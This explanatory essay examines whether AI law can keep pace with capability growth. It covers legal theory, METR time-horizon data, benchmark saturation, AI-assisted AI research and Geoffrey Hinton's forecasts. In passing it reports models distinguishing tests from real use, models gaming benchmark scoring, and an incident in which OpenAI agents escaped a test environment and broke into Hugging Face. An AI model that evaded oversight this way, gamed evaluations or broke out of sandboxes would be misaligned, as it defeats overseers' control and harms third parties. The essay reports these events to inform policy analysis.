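# The pace of AI progress and why safeguards written today may fall behind

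## The argument that law falls behind AI

The pacing problem is the claim that a technology changes faster than legislators, regulators and courts can make or revise the law that governs it. Lawyers have made this claim about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. More recently they have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. If the claim holds for them, a safeguard (any rule or measure a government or company uses to try to limit harm from AI) may no longer fit the systems in use by the time it takes effect.

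In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They list this mismatch among ten difficulties facing policymakers. The AI landscape can change while a bill is still under negotiation, so it is hard to write a rule that deals with new risks and also survives later developments. More than 100 experts worked on the report, advised by nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations.

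Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capabilities of AI systems change within months.
2. Binding rules take years to make, and may take years to revise.
3. Legislators write rules around the systems they know at the time.
4. So a rule that stays fixed will come to miss new risks or to burden harmless systems.

Dates and measurements can settle the first two premises. The third is also empirical, but it needs checking law by law, because drafters can tie a rule more or less closely to the systems of the day. The fourth is the conclusion, and the first three are not enough to support it.

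Some of the evidence for the first two premises is weaker than it looks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports delays of 435, 445 and 664 days for three US federal provisions that bear on AI, and notes that fewer than 100 days separated the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 models. But the provisions concern a hydrology fellowship, a training programme for government purchasing staff and the systems that agencies use against human trafficking, and none of them is a safeguard on frontier models. Nor does a new version number show that the risks have changed. The first premise needs a measure of capability over time, and release dates are a poor substitute.

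The gap before the fourth step is more serious. Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, pointed out in an early article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up, because general law already covers what people do with it, as fraud law covers fraud committed with a chatbot. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she recalls that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

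The conclusion that law falls behind AI holds only where a change in technology removes something that a rule relied on. Salvador (2026) reaches much the same condition in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, after reviewing 62 works on obsolete law. He defines a rule as obsolete when changed circumstances have made its underlying assumptions incorrect and, as a result, it has become less likely to do mostly good. The conclusion also assumes that the rule stays fixed, but somebody may have the power to amend it quickly and may use that power.

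### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that a society can easily steer a technology only while it is young, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. Once the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Many harms appear only when large numbers of people use the technology in ordinary life. By then firms and customers have arranged their affairs around it, and they resist changes that would cost them money.

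Later experience does not support the most pessimistic version of this argument. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls often came late but then caught up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before rules cut their emissions. Regulators could catch up because new technology caused harm in familiar ways. Even a new engine produces exhaust with familiar chemistry.

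The same article also lists the kinds of issue that have gone less well, including technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. That description fits general-purpose AI well. The article counts catching up as success only where the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible. Some AI models do not meet that condition because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) once a developer has published them.

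Collingridge thought control was still possible. He favored decisions that people could correct later, which meant keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate error. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his work.

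In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### The pacing problem and its history

The pacing problem concerns speed, while Collingridge's difficulty is that lawmakers would not know what to put in a law even if they could pass it overnight. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem in 2011 as a gap that widens from both sides, because technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures are gridlocked, agencies get stuck in their own procedures and courts take years over a case. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under frameworks that no longer suit them, and others have no meaningful oversight. For AI, *An Instrument to Evaluate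 Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the two problems as cumulative, so that officials must act without knowing the effects and through institutions that cannot keep up.

Complaints about outdated law go back much further. The works that Salvador collected begin in 1930, and the early ones are mostly about old statutes that were never repealed. Fifty of the 62 date from 2000 or later, and by then the typical fear was that new rules would become outdated too soon, perhaps before they were final. In 2009, Larry Downes summed up this idea as the "law of disruption", by which technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. An essay in The Bridge (2018) retells this history and tends to present the lag as a benefit.

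Bennett Moses is skeptical of describing law and technology as being in a race, as much of this writing does. The comparison assumes that each is at a measurable stage of progress, and it does not help a legislator identify what has gone wrong or what to repair. She proposes asking instead what happens to legal rules when a new technology makes new conduct possible.

### Four kinds of misfit

The most obvious problem she identifies is that new conduct may need its own law, such as one requiring AI developers to report incidents with their models. Several jurisdictions have begun to set up such reporting systems, because developers hold most of the evidence about their models and outsiders see little of it.

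Another problem is uncertainty, where an existing rule may well apply but lawyers cannot tell how. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, causes damage, ordinary liability law lets the victim seek compensation, but it can be unclear who should pay. The developer of the model, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the user may all share responsibility, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can be difficult to trace the harm to any particular design choice.

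A rule may also be clear but cover the wrong things. Bennett Moses imagines legislators banning vehicles from driving through a park to keep out noise and fumes. The ban would cover a future car that is silent and clean (over-inclusive), and might miss a noisy one that hovers above the grass (under-inclusive). In AI the standard example is the compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, so a model below the threshold may have the capabilities that worried legislators. If training on that scale became ordinary, the threshold would also cover products that worry nobody.

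Companies may also change what they build in response to a rule, which would make the rule even less well targeted. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists such reactions as one of four features that distinguish emerging technologies, along with scarce early information, continual change and the possibility of extreme outcomes.

Finally, a rule may become obsolete because the reason for it no longer applies. Salvador's example, taken from the legal scholar Kayleen Manwaring, is New York's requirement that drivers keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. The requirement makes sense if a human is driving, but it is hard to see what it achieves in a car that can steer and avoid collisions by itself.

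These problems need different fixes. A court can settle an uncertainty about liability in one judgment, whereas a threshold written into a statute usually stays where it is until someone with the authority to change it does so. Bennett Moses adds that the people who wrote a rule are at fault if it was unclear or badly aimed from the start. If technology has changed since, critics can accuse them of responding slowly, though not necessarily of an original mistake.

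### Time to notice, time to decide, time to apply

Salvador distinguishes obsolescence, which is the condition of a particular rule, from regulatory lag, which is a process. The lag starts when a capability or harm appears and ends when a binding rule that covers it applies. It has three parts: time to notice, time to decide and time to apply.

Officials can take a long time to notice a problem with AI even when they are watching closely. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish testing from real use. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. A legislature that wants earlier warning therefore has to obtain information that developers now hold.

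*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots that run on general AI models, divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags. The observational lag corresponds roughly to the time to notice, and the institutional lag to the time it takes to decide on a rule and apply it. The distributive lag is the time societies need to adjust to a new distribution of gains and losses, and this adjustment can continue well after a rule applies. The article acknowledges that direct evidence on the deployment of such robots is still limited.

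A hypothetical timeline shows how the parts interact. A dangerous capability appears on 1 March 2030, and the regulator notices it on 1 October. Parliament takes up new bills only in January, so it starts on this one in January 2031. It passes the bill eighteen months later, on 1 July 2032, and then gives companies two years to prepare.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to apply | Total lag |
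|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timeline | 7 months | 21 months | 24 months | 52 months |
| Regulator notices on 1 May 2030 | 2 months | 26 months | 24 months | 52 months |
| Companies get 6 months to prepare | 7 months | 21 months | 6 months | 34 months |

Better monitoring saves five months, but the bill still waits for the same January, so the total delay is unchanged. The wording is no more current either, because parliament still settles it in July 2032, two years before it first binds anyone.

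Cutting the preparation period saves far more time on paper, eighteen months, but shortening one stage helps only until another stage holds up the result. Suppose engineers need eighteen months after the vote to write the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The duty would apply from January 2033, but companies would have no agreed way of meeting it until January 2034. The lag in practice would be 46 months, six fewer than before the reform. Deciding faster also creates the problem Collingridge described, because parliament votes with less evidence.

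### Legal tools against the lag

Legislators know that their rules will become outdated, and they have several ways to deal with this. Through a delegated act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change specified parts of an EU law without a new full legislative procedure. A review clause requires a named body to re-examine a law at set dates. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A technology-neutral rule requires a result or forbids a harm without naming a particular technology. Non-binding standards, or soft law, are guidelines, codes of conduct and similar measures that courts cannot enforce directly.

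Technology-neutral drafting, which avoids naming any technology in a rule, only partly solves the problem of law becoming outdated. Bennett Moses illustrates this with car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours a single device. Setting a maximum stopping distance instead would treat all existing brakes fairly, but it would exclude a future car that stops slowly and protects people in some other way, such as by bouncing harmlessly off whatever it hits. Drafters could state the law's purpose more and more generally until it simply required everyone to preserve human life. That rule would never go out of date, but it would give a car manufacturer almost no guidance. She concludes that neutrality has to come from the legal system as a whole, including the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that adjust rules after parliament passes them.

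Marchant puts more hope in non-binding standards, which are more flexible and which regulators can abandon when they fail. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he reports that he and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 such programmes for AI. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The better programmes rely on outside institutions for enforcement. In stem cell research, for example, the leading journals accept papers only from scientists who can show that they followed the agreed standards.

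Marchant bases his case for settling for soft law partly on nanotechnology. Some participants in discussions of the technology insisted that only binding law would do, but fifteen years later, in 2021, the United States still had no law specific to it. The example shows how long binding law can take, but Marchant does not say what harm such a law would have prevented.

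## How fast AI is advancing and how long capability tests last

Most AI tests are poorly suited to checking the first premise, that capabilities change within months. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, so scores can't rise above 100 percent however much later models improve. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tries to avoid this limit by measuring how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human.

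### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled human needs to complete the task. METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure as follows.

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each stands on its own, and a program can check the result.
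2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
3. It gives the model tools for writing and running code and has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.
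4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress). One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

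A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, though people often misread it as the time the model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier task set, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

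### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 are OpenAI's, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
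| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

The first four rows come from METR's (2026) announcement of a new task set. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values for those models differ somewhat. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee adds that METR staff warned readers how noisy the figure was.

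The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on which models are included. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. When METR moved to its larger task set in January 2026, the doubling time was a similar 196 days for the full series, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Growth may well have sped up, but the choice of tasks explains part of the difference. With the older tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

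Comparing just two models gives a cruder estimate that doesn't depend on the fitted trend. The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, but using either end of it still gives a doubling time between three and a half and five and a half months. "Within months" is therefore a fair description on these tasks, even on cautious assumptions.

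METR published its newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It covers publicly available models. According to an account in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

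### Forty months of growth

The European Union took about 40 months to bring its AI Act from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force, in August 2024. If a quantity doubles at a constant rate, its growth over any period is

growth = 2^(months / doubling time)

Over 40 months, the horizon grows about 52-fold if it doubles every seven months (5.7 doublings) and about 1,000-fold if it doubles every four months (ten doublings).

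| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth over 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 52-fold |
| 131 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 630-fold |
| 4 months | a round figure common in the press | 1,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | press reports of METR's November 2026 update | 2,200-fold |
| 89 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 13,000-fold |

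The larger numbers apply to a procedure of the same length that began more recently, and only if growth continues at that rate. They do not apply to the period when the EU was legislating, because the shorter doubling times come mostly from later models. Rounding also affects the results. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, but it is closer to six and a half, and using the exact figure raises the increase from 52-fold to 74-fold.

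The calculation shows how sensitive any long projection is to the doubling time. It does not measure risk, since a model that can handle tasks 50 times as long is not 50 times as dangerous. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the wider point that no existing measure of AI capability works like a temperature scale, where each degree is an equal increase.

Some dangers may also depend on when a particular ability appears. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tracks how accurately the company's models predict text they have not seen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises his account that major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged after that measure passed a certain level, though it had not been obvious beforehand that they would. One doubling that brings such an ability could matter more to a legislator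 than several without one.

### Tests that run out

METR's method needs some tasks that the model fails, because otherwise the data cannot show where the curve falls to 50%. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, a little over six months later, it published results from a set with longer tasks. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 in that time.

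Models have approached the top score on other tests almost as quickly. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch had corrected the collection in the meantime, so the two scores are not for identical problems, but the corrections cannot account for a change of that size.

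According to the same announcement, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games on which no leading model had reached 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, also ran Astra with its own standard software, without OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, and Astra scored 62.7%. A rule based on an ARC-AGI-3 score would have to specify the software around the model as well as the test.

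OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company's audit had found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can inflate scores. It also found that many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores.

A law that relies on evaluations has all these weaknesses. Suppose a legislature in mid-2025 had imposed extra duties on any model that solved more than half of FrontierMath Tier 4. No model would have qualified at first. By late 2026 the rule would have covered Astra, but regulators could not have used it to tell whether the next model was slightly or vastly more capable, because in either case the model would score close to 100%.

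Saturation is a bigger problem when a low score is used as evidence of safety. If a model fails nearly every task in a cybersecurity test, a regulator has some reason to think it cannot carry out serious attacks. A model that passes nearly all of them may still not be dangerous in practice, but the test no longer gives the regulator that reason. Someone then has to build a harder test or find other evidence, such as proof that the safeguards around the model work. Pachocki also expects current methods of auditing models' behaviour to get worse.

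A technology-neutral rule could avoid naming any test, and a delegated act could replace a named test that was no longer useful. Either way, someone has to keep producing good tests, and METR spent six months on a single set.

### Reliability and real work

Critics of METR's chart object most often to its 50% success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it a low bar and argues that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI. Raising the threshold to 80% shortens Mythos Preview's time horizon from at least 16 hours to about 4.

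The formula for the curve also gives horizons at higher success rates. For p to equal 80%, (t/h)^b must equal one quarter, so if h is 16 hours and t is 4 hours, b must be 1. On the same curve, the horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%. These last two values are only illustrative. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

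Reliability matters more for some uses than for others. A firm that uses a model to do its accounts needs it to be right nearly every time, but an attacker who can easily try again may need only one success. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring 80% reliability shortens the horizon without making its growth much slower.

The tasks are a more serious problem. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too artificial, because few punish mistakes and none involve dealing with other people or AI agents. Witkin also argues that the group of humans METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges much of this. Its human times are closest to what a new employee or freelancer would need, and an expert who already knew the project would be quicker. The models it tests also do worse on messier tasks.

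Companies have begun to publish results from their own research work, and these are much lower than benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Using such data, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour. Benchmark-based estimates are more than 30 times higher.

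Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. But OpenAI's figures show that its agents improved quickly at lower success rates. In March they succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Some of the gain may come from researchers giving the agents different work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, notes that OpenAI itself warned about this.

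AI models have improved less at work that calls for judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its employees' real work and none met the standard it expects of staff.

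These results weaken forecasts of rapid automation more than the first premise. A rule about hiring software or medical advice may stay current longer than METR's chart suggests, because progress in those areas depends on tasks that are hard to check. Cybersecurity is closer to the work METR tests, so a rule about it has less time before it becomes outdated.

### A steady index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it does not depend on any single test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two models that lead the index, are among those that fell short in Hong's trial. According to iXBT, Epoch says the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

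A constant yearly gain in index points can still mean fast progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, a five-point gain went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own trend. Sceptics take comfort from the index's straight line because an explosive take-off should bend it upwards. The line is evidence against a further acceleration across the industry, but legislators would still have to cope with the existing pace.

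The pace of progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models intensively in those fields because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although Epoch had too little early data to be confident.

### AI in AI research

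If models help build their successors, progress may be faster next year than it is today. Anthropic has committed to having stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe it had reached that point, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems).

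METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

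Whether this overturns Anthropic's August statement depends on how one counts the acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is less than a doubling. METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so it could be a doubling or much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

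Outsiders can check little of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

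Other factors may explain at least part of the speed-up. METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR gave these polls very little weight.

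An earlier METR experiment found a much smaller contribution from AI. It compared how much humans and AI agents must spend to get the same result in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the six models METR tested were cheaper than people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300, and that the best of them improved the record by about 1.5%. Both findings can be right, because METR's later report on Anthropic includes newer, unreleased models.

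Regulators can take months longer to notice an acceleration because of those unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

### Forecasts

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In early 2026 a forecaster put the leading 50% time horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and the forecaster explained the mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the press reports of a working week for Astra are right, the outcome is near the top of the forecaster's range. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, overestimated progress. On a similar scale, its fast scenario had models completing tasks by late 2026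 that take people months.

Predictions about automated research differ even more. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and Pachocki expects that a rush of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027. Naam thinks such extrapolations start from benchmark results that do not hold in real work. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it expressed no confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

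## Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, is among the forecasters who have had to revise their estimates. He began working on neural networks, the mathematical models behind today's AI, as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 1986 he proposed a way to predict the next word in a sequence. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes this as the foundation of today's large language models. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify everyday objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for about ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun,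 and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### Why he left Google

Hinton announced his resignation from Google in a New York Times interview published on 1 May 2023. He said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and that a part of him regretted his life's work. On Twitter the same day, he denied the article's implication that he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without having to think about the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly".

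The misreading is understandable because he had also told the newspaper that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he quit. His actual complaint was about competition. He said Google had been a "proper steward" until the previous year, careful not to release anything harmful. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, threatening Google's main business, and Google began racing to release the same kind of technology. Hinton thought this race might be impossible to stop.

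Hinton expected false pictures and text to spread until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, notes that fake images of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had already spread across the internet a few weeks earlier. Hinton also thought AI would take over drudge work and perhaps much more, and he saw no easy way to keep "bad actors" from using it. In the longer term, he worried about systems that learn unexpected behaviour from their data, especially once people let them run the code they write.

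He had also changed his mind about timing. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and that he obviously no longer thought so. Prakash reports that he had been more exact in March 2023, when he told CBS that his estimate for general-purpose AI had fallen from between 20 and 50 years to "20 years or less". The two older ranges differ, perhaps because they referred to different milestones, neither of which he defined. But the change was large, since the 20 years he gave CBS as his new maximum had been his old minimum.

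Part of the reason was PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton told Lazarus in a Spectator interview that this shocked him and led him to conclude that AI might be a much better form of intelligence than the human kind.

### From the last five years to the next five

Hinton argued in the New York Times that if you compare AI at the time with AI five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards", the result is scary.

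The result of Hinton's argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure progress. GPT-4's time horizon in 2023 was 3.5 minutes, so the gain over the previous five years was at most 3.5 minutes. Adding the same gain again gives at most 7 minutes in 2028, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Taken literally, Hinton's method greatly underestimated progress on this scale. It works much better on the Epoch index, which has risen in a nearly straight line.

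He also assumed that whatever had driven the earlier progress would keep driving it. In 2023 that was largely the growing amount of training data. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them compute for longer while they answer. So the trend continued partly for reasons that a forecaster looking at the previous five years could not have counted on.

Hinton told the BBC on 2 May that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but was worse at reasoning, and that he expected such systems to improve "quite fast" (Fortune, 2023). Scores on FrontierMath show that they have. The five years he had in mind run until May 2028, but his forecast of capabilities has held up well so far.

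His forecast of danger also depends on people's ability to control AI systems improving more slowly than the systems' capabilities, and a trend in capability alone cannot show whether that will happen. His worry about AI systems running their own code is easier to test against events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

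### His forecasts since 2023

For some time Hinton gave no dates or probabilities. In October 2023 he told the American programme 60 Minutes that he could not see a path that guaranteed safety, according to Fortune (2023). When he won the Nobel Prize a year later, Fortune (2024) quoted his warning that AI systems might become more intelligent than people and "could decide to take over".

Lazarus pressed Hinton for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people. Hinton did not want to give a number, but he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal: with two alternatives and very little understanding, one should say 50 per cent. This rule is flawed because the answer depends on how one lists the alternatives. If they are that AI kills humanity, takes control without killing anyone, or does neither, each gets a third.

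By April 2025, Hinton put the chance that AI would eventually take control from humans at 10 to 20 per cent, TechSpot reports. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same range for AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. Extinction should be less likely than loss of control, since AI could take control and leave people alive. Also in April 2025, Hinton said that AI had developed even faster than he expected, partly because of agents (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

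Hinton still sounded fairly calm when he spoke by video link to a conference in Geneva in April 2026, saying that humans "still have a lot of control" (Malay Mail, 2026). But he said nobody knew whether people could coexist with superintelligent AI, which would surpass them at nearly all intellectual work. He could think of very few cases in which a much more intelligent thing had left a less intelligent one free.

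After the attack on Hugging Face, Hinton began to give deadlines. Mint reports that in September 2026 he told members of the US Congress that people had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to control AI. In a Guardian interview of 13 October, he said people had "a couple of years to adapt". In another interview, which Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates to 3 November, he said it would become clear within a decade, perhaps sooner, whether humanity could manage the dangers.

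The decade is compatible with the shorter periods, because the time to put safeguards in place can run out long before anyone knows the outcome. The difference between one year and two is harder to explain, but he was probably just speaking loosely. He also named no event that would mark the end of the one-year period, so nobody will be able to say in the autumn of 2027 whether he was right.

His November forecast of an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027 is more definite. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) gives his examples: an AI-based attack that causes serious power cuts or one that paralyses the financial system for a week. In September he had called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl", but by November he was comparing it to the smaller accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, with the AI Chernobyl still to come. He thought the world would recover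 from that disaster and that political leaders, apart from Donald Trump, would finally see the danger.

Hinton does not call himself a "doomer". "My gut is that we're still in control," he told the Guardian in the November interview, according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*. Later that month, Kennedy (2026) asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and Hinton replied that there was "a significant chance of that" (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

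### His advice to governments

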